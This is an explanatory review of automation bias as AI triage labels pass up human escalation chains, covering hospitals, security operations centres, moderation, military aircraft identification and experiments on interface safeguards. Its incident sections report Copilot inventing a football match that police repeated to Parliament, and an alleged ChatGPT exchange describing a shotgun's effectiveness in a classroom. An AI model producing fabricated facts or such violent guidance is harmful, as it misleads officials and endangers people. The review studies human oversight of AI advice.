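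The records now show 82 serious cases, of which the first reviewer caught 80, or 98 per cent, although her true catch rate is 80 per cent. She has also heard of 120 unnecessary escalations but only two misses, so she may learn to escalate less.

Checking a sample of dismissed reports would correct the record, but the sample has to be large. Only about one dismissed report in 490 is serious, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one serious report. An independent source of outcomes helps more, as interval cancers did in the MASAI trial. Hotlines and security teams often lack such a source, because families may never report abuse and intruders try not to be noticed.

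The same gap can affect the next version of the software. *CORTEX* (2025) describes security systems that learn to triage from analysts' past decisions. One of them, AACT, imitates those decisions to close harmless alerts automatically and escalate critical ones. If the hotline trained a model this way, the 18 undiscovered serious reports would enter the training data as harmless. A model that learned to dismiss them would appear correct in any test that used the reviewers' decisions as the right answers. If the reviewers had dismissed those reports because of the old model's labels, the new model would learn from the old model's mistakes, recorded as human judgements.

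*CORTEX* also says that such systems have low reported false-negative rates, meaning they miss few real threats. A rate calculated against analysts' decisions would leave out every attack that both the analysts and the software missed.

### Security alerts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. First-tier analysts either close each alert or escalate it.

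In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 such centres about large language models. Most wanted the models to assist analysts rather than replace them. However, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said the company already used one to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. One participant said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," and participants rated over-reliance as the greatest risk, mainly because it could let an attack through.

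A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager predicted that staff could skip one review because the tool had been working well, then skip more, until the model was making decisions that no one had chosen to hand over. Participants also thought that less experienced analysts trust automated suggestions more, and some argued that only experts can reliably spot the errors. If they are right, the problem is worst at the first tier, where the least experienced analysts usually work and a wrong dismissal is least likely to be reviewed.

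These findings are participants' opinions rather than measured error rates. The interviewers had also given participants a list of five risks to rate, including over-reliance, and Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made those risks more prominent in people's minds. They propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model.

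Some of the participants' proposed safeguards depend on reviewers, whether people or models, making independent errors. One participant described requiring at least two people to approve a new response plan, and others suggested using a second model to check the first. But two models can share a weakness, especially if both lack the same information. One participant's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspected data theft because it lacked the backup schedule. A second model without the schedule could easily have flagged them too.

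The summary a senior analyst reads may also be incomplete. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were more readable and consistent. A senior analyst who reads only the summary cannot notice what is missing from it, but the study did not examine the decisions that followed.

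The model's influence may also be harder to see than a label. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites another study, of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. But an analyst who bases a decision on a model's interpretation can pass on its mistake as her own finding, with no label to warn the next person.

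There is little direct evidence on escalation decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) states that few studies have examined how confidence displays and similar signals affect those decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports a controlled study that recorded how often participants changed their first triage judgement after reading an AI explanation. The study directly measured the model's influence on one person, but not what a second analyst would do with the changed judgement.

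### Content moderation

On online platforms, a case may have no second reviewer. *Venire* (2024) notes that volunteer moderation teams are short of time, so one person usually decides each case. The system it presents uses past decisions to predict which cases moderators would disagree about, then sends those to a panel. In tests, the system made decisions more consistent and revealed hidden disagreements.

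Choosing cases this way lets a post get a second look even if the first moderator would have dismissed it. But Venire looks for disagreement, so it cannot help when all the moderators make the same mistake, and their decisions can be consistent but wrong.

Moderators do not always accept a model's labels. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) recounts a trial on a Reddit forum in which a model reported comments it classed as toxic. It raised so many false alarms that the moderators asked the researchers to switch it off. An anecdote about a 2022 model is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that the first reviewer can stop a bad label from going further up the chain.

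*ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that could measure how an AI label affects a single reviewer. Participants judged whether the last reply in each of 28 chatbot conversations was toxic, either unaided or with one of several kinds of AI hint, including a bare "toxic" or "not toxic" label. Each participant worked alone, so the experiment could not show whether a second moderator would catch the first one's mistake.

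### Identifying military aircraft

The largest experiment in the three settings is military. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants had ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds, after giving an initial answer, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

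Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Having a better-tested adviser raised this by less than two percentage points. Neither the human nor the AI was consistently more persuasive. Participants changed their answers more often for the human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was less tested.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know just enough about AI to overestimate it. But they counted changes after both right and wrong advice. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5, so many had good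 reason to take advice.

The human analyst in the experiment corresponds to an earlier reviewer in an escalation chain, and the algorithm corresponds to the label. The experiment shows that people respond to each. However, no participant saw both the algorithm's answer and the view of an analyst who had already seen that answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people would count the two as separate evidence.

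Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 participants of similar age and education from the original survey. They estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, and the public 18.2 per cent, in the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They adjusted these estimates for practice scores, which were higher among the cadets (77 per cent against 52). The comparison does not show that military education caused the difference, because the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets differed from the public in much besides their training.

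Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that this was the more common mistake. The figure is doubtful. They say it covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis includes about 2,100 rounds, roughly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The AI should have contradicted the participant in only about half of those. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include rounds in which participants kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with.

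Air-defence accidents have happened both when crews relied too much on automation and when they rejected its correct output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died after the American Patriot missile system's identification software failed. They attribute the accidents partly to crews' established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

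### Which links researchers have measured

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The label changes the first reviewer's judgement | Measured in medicine, crisis calls and aircraft identification, but hardly at all in security triage |
| An earlier human judgement changes the next person's | Measured with advice from a supposed colleague, as in the aircraft and grading experiments, but not in a working chain |
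| The next person counts the label and the earlier judgement as separate evidence | Plausible, since radiologists made a similar mistake with an AI's prediction and their own reading |
| Wrong dismissals distort records and retraining | Follows from how such systems learn, but nobody in these studies measured the size of the effect |

An organisation could test the third link by giving senior reviewers the same cases and randomly showing them the label, the first reviewer's decision, both or neither. If the label and a decision based on it moved senior reviewers much further than the label alone, the reviewers would be counting the same evidence twice.

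### False information passed up a police force

In one British case, an AI system's mistake travelled up an escalation chain. In November 2025, West Midlands Police wanted to stop Israeli fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match in Birmingham. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Iannacci and Karanasios, 2026) reports that the force's claims of past disorder relied partly on false output from Microsoft's Copilot, including a match against West Ham United that never took place. Senior officers repeated the information in safety meetings and later to Members of Parliament. A parliamentary committee found that the force had trusted it without proper scrutiny.

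Anyone who accepted the output without checking a fixture list showed what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. The senior officers may not have shown this bias, because if they did not know that the claim came from an AI, they were trusting their colleagues. Officers who already favoured a ban might also have accepted a convenient claim from any source.

### OpenAI's decision not to call the police

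On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had banned an account linked to the shooter eight months earlier. OpenAI has publicly described both the flag on the account and the human decision that followed.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that systems that scan for misuse detected the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* adds that management decided against it. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian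 Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold, which CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

The record does not support calling this automation bias. The software flagged the account, so staff could not have been reassured by the lack of an alert, and none of these sources mentions an automated recommendation against calling the police. Staff acted on the flag by reviewing the account and banning it. They had to decide whether the messages met a threshold the company had set.

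OpenAI says it set a high threshold because a false escalation can distress a young person and their family if police arrive unannounced, and because referrals raise privacy concerns. To judge whether the threshold was reasonable, one would need to know how many accounts OpenAI had flagged for similar messages, how many of those users went on to hurt someone, and what the reviewers saw. paNOW's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (September 2026) described an article alleging that ChatGPT had told the shooter how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If the reviewers saw that exchange, their decision is harder to defend than if it came later or on another account.

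The decision also kept the police from combining the messages with what they already knew. Castanet reports that officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns. Those visits were evidence from a different source, which the last step in a chain should add. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister that the shooter had evaded the ban with a second account, as Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports. The company discovered the second account only after the police had named the shooter. It promised stronger procedures for contacting the police and a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement. By 26 February, it said that it would have sent the original messages to the police under changes it had already made, according to the Centre for Media,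 Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

A lower threshold will produce more referrals, and OpenAI will learn from the police that some of them were unnecessary. It has no comparable way to learn whether it was wrong about the accounts it still doesn't refer. The account in this case came to public attention only because of the shooting.

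## Changing what the reviewer sees and when

An escalation chain gains most when the first reviewer examines the case independently. The most direct way to ensure this is to hide the software's label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Designers can also warn reviewers that the software makes mistakes, explain its recommendation, show its confidence level, show the recommendation only for some cases, or replace it with a descriptive flag, as in the crisis-call experiment. Any of these measures can make reviewers ignore good advice as well as bad, so a fair test has to count both.

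### Judging before seeing the advice

A nurse who opens a record and sees a recommended triage level of 4 may anchor on it and stop assessing the patient too early. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this with an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea is older than its use with AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, deliberate pauses, and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

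Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of cognitive forcing with AI advice. The 199 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

In one version of cognitive forcing, participants chose first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they waited 30 seconds and were told that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, participants also worked with the suggestion and an explanation shown from the start, or with no AI.

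| Right ingredient removed | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost by seeing the advice. It made no difference to accuracy over all meals, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Judging by the figures, participants in those cases picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 72 per cent when they saw the advice at once.

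The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants rated the systems with a forcing step as more complex. Participants who most trusted the AI or wanted to keep using it did worst when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its interface by staff preference could therefore end up with one that lets bad advice go unchecked.

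*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested having experts make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each showed any of 33 findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessment along with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers, clicked a button to reveal the AI's assessment, and could then revise their answers.

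The radiologists who judged first reported 65 per cent of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 71 per cent in the other group. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66 per cent, compared with 62 per cent) but less often when it was right (94 per cent, compared with 96 per cent).

By these figures, judging first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong about 6 per cent of the time. With so few radiologists, the estimates are rough, and the four-point gain could be due to chance. Still, when most of the advice is right, a small loss on right advice can outweigh a larger gain on wrong advice. Judging first is easier to justify where the AI's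 mistakes do much more harm than its correct answers do good, for example when it rates an emergency as routine.

The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their answers, revising 70 of 10,560, including about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI. The Dutch physicians who saw a risk score after making their plans also rarely changed them. People who judge first may anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's.

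Two other results are more encouraging for triage. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so judging first did not measurably slow the work. The order also made little difference for life-threatening findings, where the radiologists reported 67 per cent of the AI's flags when they saw them from the start and 65 per cent when they judged first. For other findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists worked harder on the dangerous findings, but made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

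A dispatcher has much less than 190 seconds to decide. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, cites an experiment that compared giving people advice before their first decision, after it, or in a mixture of the two. The experiment's results suggest that people under time pressure balance speed and accuracy better when the advice comes first. Time pressure may also make people stick with whatever came first, whether the advice or their own answer.

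Cognitive forcing has failed in at least one task similar to escalation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were least effective for participants with a low need for cognition, the trait of enjoying mental effort. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people who score high on this trait make better decisions with AI and benefit more from cognitive forcing. If so, the staff who most need help making decisions with AI would benefit least from cognitive forcing.

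### Heart sounds and a failing AI

All of these experiments used an AI whose accuracy stayed the same. A harder test is whether people who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation notice when the system malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues examined this in a randomised trial, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026).

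Forty-eight participants, whom the article calls physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with two moving images of the sound. Half of the participants saw the AI's label before they heard the recording. The others listened, answered, saw the label, and could then listen again and change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier testing, but they had set the labels themselves so that its accuracy fell after every ten recordings. In the final ten, they also paired each sound with images from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

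| Recordings | AI labels that were right | The AI's mistakes | Final answers that were right, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above 60%, but below the unaided level |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above 50%, but below the unaided level |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58%, below the unaided level |

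The unaided level comes from the initial answers of the group that judged first, whose accuracy did not change significantly during the experiment. Participants would have done better by accepting every label while the AI was working well, and by working without it once it began to fail.

Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, when every label was wrong, the group that judged first gave the right final answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the other group. That gap could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The groups' scores over all four blocks did not differ significantly either (P = 0.72). Since the group that judged first was behind in the last block, it was probably slightly ahead in the earlier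 ones. The trial therefore does not show that judging first does harm, and it is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The participants who gave up a correct first answer had already listened to the evidence, so their deference resembles the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. But deferring was not obviously irrational. Suppose a doctor classifies 75 per cent of heart sounds correctly on her own, and her errors are unrelated to those of an AI that really is 96 per cent accurate. When the two disagree, the AI is right eight times in nine, so she should defer until she has reason to think it no longer performs as advertised.

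The number of disagreements could have given her that reason. If the AI were 96 per cent accurate, she would expect to disagree with it on 3 recordings in 10. In the last block, she would have disagreed on 7 or 8. But only 6 of the 48 participants, three from each group, mentioned declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 10 of the 24 who saw the label first and 8 of the 24 who judged first had noticed.

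Participants seem to have doubted themselves before the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the first answers had fallen by the third block, although they were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not fall measurably until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to question their own judgement. Software that collects first judgements could count how often they differ from the AI's and alert someone when disagreements increase, but the trial did not test this.

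The sample was unusual and the failure was extreme. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, only 11 were experienced doctors, and nearly half reported no professional experience. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study, who had a median of nine years' experience, held to their first answers much more firmly. The system's accuracy fell from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, whereas a real malfunction might affect only one kind of patient. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results, and the mismatched images make the last block hard to interpret.

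The first block is closest to ordinary use, but it contained only one wrong label. The trial is therefore better evidence about a system that has broken down than about rare mistakes by a working one. It gives hospitals good reason not to rely on judging first to detect a breakdown.

### Warnings about error

A warning is meant to correct overtrust before a person sees any advice, and takes only a few seconds to read. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested several wordings with laypeople.

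Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. They judged each tissue sample by whether it contained more dark cells or more light ones. A label from a supposed AI appeared above the sample, and participants could follow or ignore it. The label was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples, all of which had the same mixture of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had learned to repeat its mistake.

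In the first experiment, some participants read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table shows how often participants misclassified the mixture that the AI got wrong.

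| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

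In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message significantly reduced errors compared with no message, but only in the second half of the AI phase. Participants who saw this message also made fewer errors on average than those who saw the message stressing accuracy, but that difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy is therefore unproven.

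The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment, but when Vicente and Matute repeated the test, it made hardly any difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the repeat does not show that the warning had a lasting effect. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people, because by then only the unwarned group still differed significantly from the group that had never used the AI, but this does not compare the warned and unwarned groups directly.

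The bottom row shows that people working without the AI got 96 per cent of these samples right, so people would lose little by ignoring it. The experiments therefore could not measure how much a warning reduces accuracy when staff need the advice. Warned participants did about as well as the others on samples that the AI labelled correctly, but they could have classified those correctly without it.

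Results were equally mixed for the visual-search messages and the "Verify" instructions described earlier. The Pakistani doctors could still be misled by planted errors after their AI course.

A general warning also doesn't help staff decide which recommendations to doubt. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it can lower the level of reliance but does little to improve discrimination. A more specific warning might work better, such as a notice that the software tends to underestimate the urgency of older patients who have no chest pain. A nurse could apply that to the 74-year-old woman in the waiting room without becoming more suspicious of every other recommendation. The hospital would first have to know where its software fails.

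### When an explanation helps

An explanation can expose a mistake if it contains something the reviewer can check quickly. Suppose the software explains the woman's level 4 by citing the absence of chest pain and a pulse of 78. If the monitor beside the nurse shows 118, she can see at once that the software used an old reading. But if both facts are correct, the explanation makes level 4 look better justified while leaving out the woman's grey skin and sweating, which the software never recorded. The nurse has to assess the patient herself to notice that these signs are missing from the explanation.

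*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This fits the idea that people skip checks to save effort, and suggests that explanations will be better at exposing a wrong pulse reading than a wrong overall judgement of urgency.

People may miss an AI's mistake even when its explanation reveals it. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and its mistakes came from failing to recognise the one with the most carbohydrate. Participants could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the photograph. When the advice and explanation appeared at once, they found the right ingredient on only 8 per cent of the meals the AI got wrong.

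Recent work gives little reason to treat explanations as a general safeguard. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

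The average may hide differences between users. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians also deferred particularly strongly when they read a language model's explanation before forming a view. A hospital that wants explanations to serve as a check therefore has a reason to show them after the reviewer's first judgement, although judging first has had mixed results on its own.

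Explanations can also be designed for users to correct. *AI Watchdog* mentions a system that split a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit, which made them better at checking and steering the result. A triage screen could similarly list the readings and symptoms the software used and let the nurse correct them. The same article describes an experiment in which people received partial solutions and had to finish the reasoning themselves. They relied less on wrong answers than they did with no explanation, but partial solutions were less effective than complete ones.

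### Confidence displays

A confidence display addresses discrimination directly by marking the recommendations that deserve more doubt. It can do this only if the software's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the predictions it gives an 80 per cent probability turn out to be correct. Staff also have to respond to the difference, which the Swedish dispatchers hardly did. The meal experiment added a line stating the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but people did no better than with the explanation alone.

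Fogliato and colleagues' experiment suggests that people respond more to a category than to a number. The veterinary radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle beside any finding at 60 per cent or more.

| The AI's confidence | Reported by radiologists who saw the AI at once | Reported by radiologists who judged first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
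| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

A few points of extra confidence can hardly justify reporting a finding more than twice as often. After allowing for the gradual effect of rising confidence, Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the triangle raised the reporting rate by 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the AI's output immediately and by 11 when they made their own judgment first. Judging first seems to have weakened the triangle's effect. For designers, the threshold at which a flag appears may matter more than the number shown beside it.

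However, a coarse display can work about as well as an exact one. In the earlier online fact-checking experiment, people classified statements about as accurately when an AI gave one of only three probabilities as when it gave the exact figure. They did significantly better with either display than with no AI. The researchers call the three-level version a "stoplight", but participants saw probabilities, not colours or words, so the experiment did not test whether a red light has an effect of its own.

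### Deciding which cases get advice

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used the same experiment to study whether a person should handle every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, first released in 2025 and revised in August 2026, proposes a method for deciding which cases to automate, which to give to a person with AI advice, and which to leave to a person alone. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and the AI, GPT-4o, supplied a calibrated probability, x, that each statement was true.

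The method compares two quantities:

accuracy of the AI alone = x or 1 − x, whichever is larger

V(x) = the share of cases that people classify correctly after seeing the probability x

Researchers estimate V by showing people the AI's probabilities and scoring their answers. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true, and people who see this figure are right 88 per cent of the time. The AI alone would be right 95 per cent of the time, so the statement should go to the AI. If the AI gives 60 per cent and people who see that figure are right 70 per cent of the time, the statement should go to a person.

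The shape of V determines how much to tell that person. Suppose people are right 69 per cent of the time when the AI gives 55 per cent, 72 per cent when it gives 65, and 77 per cent when it gives 75. If half of the statements are at 55 and half at 75, showing the exact figures produces an average accuracy of 73 per cent. Showing only the average, 65, for every statement would produce 72. Whenever V is convex, meaning that it curves upwards as it does here, exact figures are at least as good as vaguer ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated a V with this shape.

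They used the estimates to predict how accurate people and AI would be under five policies, then tested the policies in a second stage.

| Policy | When the AI is confident | When the AI is uncertain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate, show probabilities | AI decides | Person sees the AI's probability | Most accurate |
| Automate, hide probabilities | AI decides | Person works alone | Not distinguishable from the most accurate |
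| Person decides, exact display | Person sees the probability | Person sees the probability | Most accurate without automation |
| Person decides, three-level display | Person sees one of three probabilities | Person sees one of three probabilities | Not distinguishable from the exact display |
| Person decides alone | Person works alone | Person works alone | Significantly worse than the exact display |

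All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The comparison between the top two policies matters most for interface design. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its uncertain predictions on the rest added almost nothing. The earlier radiology study suggested the same.

People put in less effort after seeing a confident prediction. This saves time if the prediction is right, but it weakens the human check on the mistakes that look most convincing. In this experiment the loss was small, and hiding confident predictions would have made people less accurate, because the information in them helped accuracy more than the reduced effort hurt it.

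The larger problem was that people were overconfident in their own information. This made them less accurate than the AI on statements where its prediction was confident, even when they could see that prediction. The radiology study attributed a similar pattern to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may depend on the task or on how researchers separate the two explanations.

The method depends on V staying the same when the policy changes. A reviewer who sees only the difficult cases might become tired, lose practice on the ordinary ones, or start to interpret a 60 per cent prediction differently. The second stage supports this assumption for laypeople in a short online task, but not for a nurse over several months. An organisation would also need cases with known answers to estimate V, which escalation teams often lack.

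Accuracy is also the wrong goal when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. In the dispatch example, escalating the unflagged calls with laboured breathing adds far more false escalations than correct ones. That lowers accuracy, so a method that maximised only accuracy would let the software close every unflagged call. Yet those escalations were worthwhile when a miss was 50 times as harmful as a false escalation. The method can be used with other goals, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before it can recommend which calls to automate.

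Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Instead of running a new experiment, they assumed that people would respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produced it. People may have more to contribute in triage, because a nurse can see and question a patient, while the software has only the information someone has entered.

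### The measures compared

Among the tests in this table, only the one with Swedish dispatchers took place in a working service.

| Measure | Error it targets | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first and other cognitive forcing | Anchoring on the advice and ending the search early | People followed fewer wrong suggestions in the meal experiment, but judging first brought no overall gain in the heart-sound trial | Less benefit from correct advice, and possibly slower decisions under pressure |
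| Warning about errors | Overtrust | A general warning almost halved errors in one experiment but hardly changed them in a repeat while the AI was on | May reduce trust in correct advice too |
| Explanation | Accepting advice without checking it | Five studies found less over-reliance only when checking was easier than solving | Can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Confidence display | Treating strong and weak recommendations alike | Fact-checkers did better with probabilities than without AI, but Swedish dispatchers barely responded to colours | Less human effort when the AI is confident |
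| Selective assistance | Human mistakes on cases that the AI handles better, and poor use of its advice | Predictions for five fact-checking policies were within 1.6 points of the results | Nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes |

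## Staffing, accountability and the legal duty of human oversight

Even a well-designed screen is of little use to a reviewer who cannot act on her doubts. A nurse who doubts a suggested triage level of 4 needs a few minutes to examine the patient and a way to see the readings behind the suggestion. She also needs permission to enter a different level, and an employer who will not punish her unfairly if she is wrong. Managers control most of these conditions, and the law has begun to regulate some of them.

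### Whether a reviewer can afford to disagree

Time per case is the easiest condition to measure. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, Knight describes large American health plans whose software may generate thousands of recommendations a day, many of them about denying claims. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, skim the rest and approve the batch, and the system records the reviewer's name and the time of approval.

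If one reviewer receives 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she has 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check 160 and has to approve the other 840 unchecked. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, she will check about eight of those 50. Checking all 1,000 in one shift would take seven reviewers.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an extreme case, the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender to list potential targets during the war in Gaza. They cite evidence that analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after only a few seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to check the targets, the killings that resulted from errors should be attributed to wrongful use of the system rather than to automation bias.

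Extra time helps only if the reviewer can get access to the evidence. Allegheny County's call screeners could look up the family records that their tool had misread, but a senior security analyst who receives only a summary has nothing to check it against. She may also lack real authority. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for staff to accept the software's output, even when they have a formal right to override it.

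Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that fear of blame can also lead experts to defer to AI. An expert who imagines having to defend a mistaken override may decide it is less risky to agree with the AI.

A little arithmetic shows how strong this pressure can be. Let q be the probability, given everything the nurse knows, that the software is wrong and she is right. If the two possible mistakes would harm the patient equally, she should override whenever q is above 50 per cent. If she only wants to minimise the blame she can expect, her threshold is different:

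override if q exceeds blame for a mistaken override ÷ (blame for a mistaken override + blame for a mistake shared with the software)

If a nurse is blamed four times as much for wrongly overriding the software as for wrongly accepting its suggestion, she minimises her expected blame by overriding it only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. A nurse who is 70 per cent sure therefore protects herself by accepting the suggestion.

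### What people are held accountable for

Employers often tell staff they are responsible for the final decision, whatever the software suggests. In the 1998 cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But that finding came from an unplanned analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

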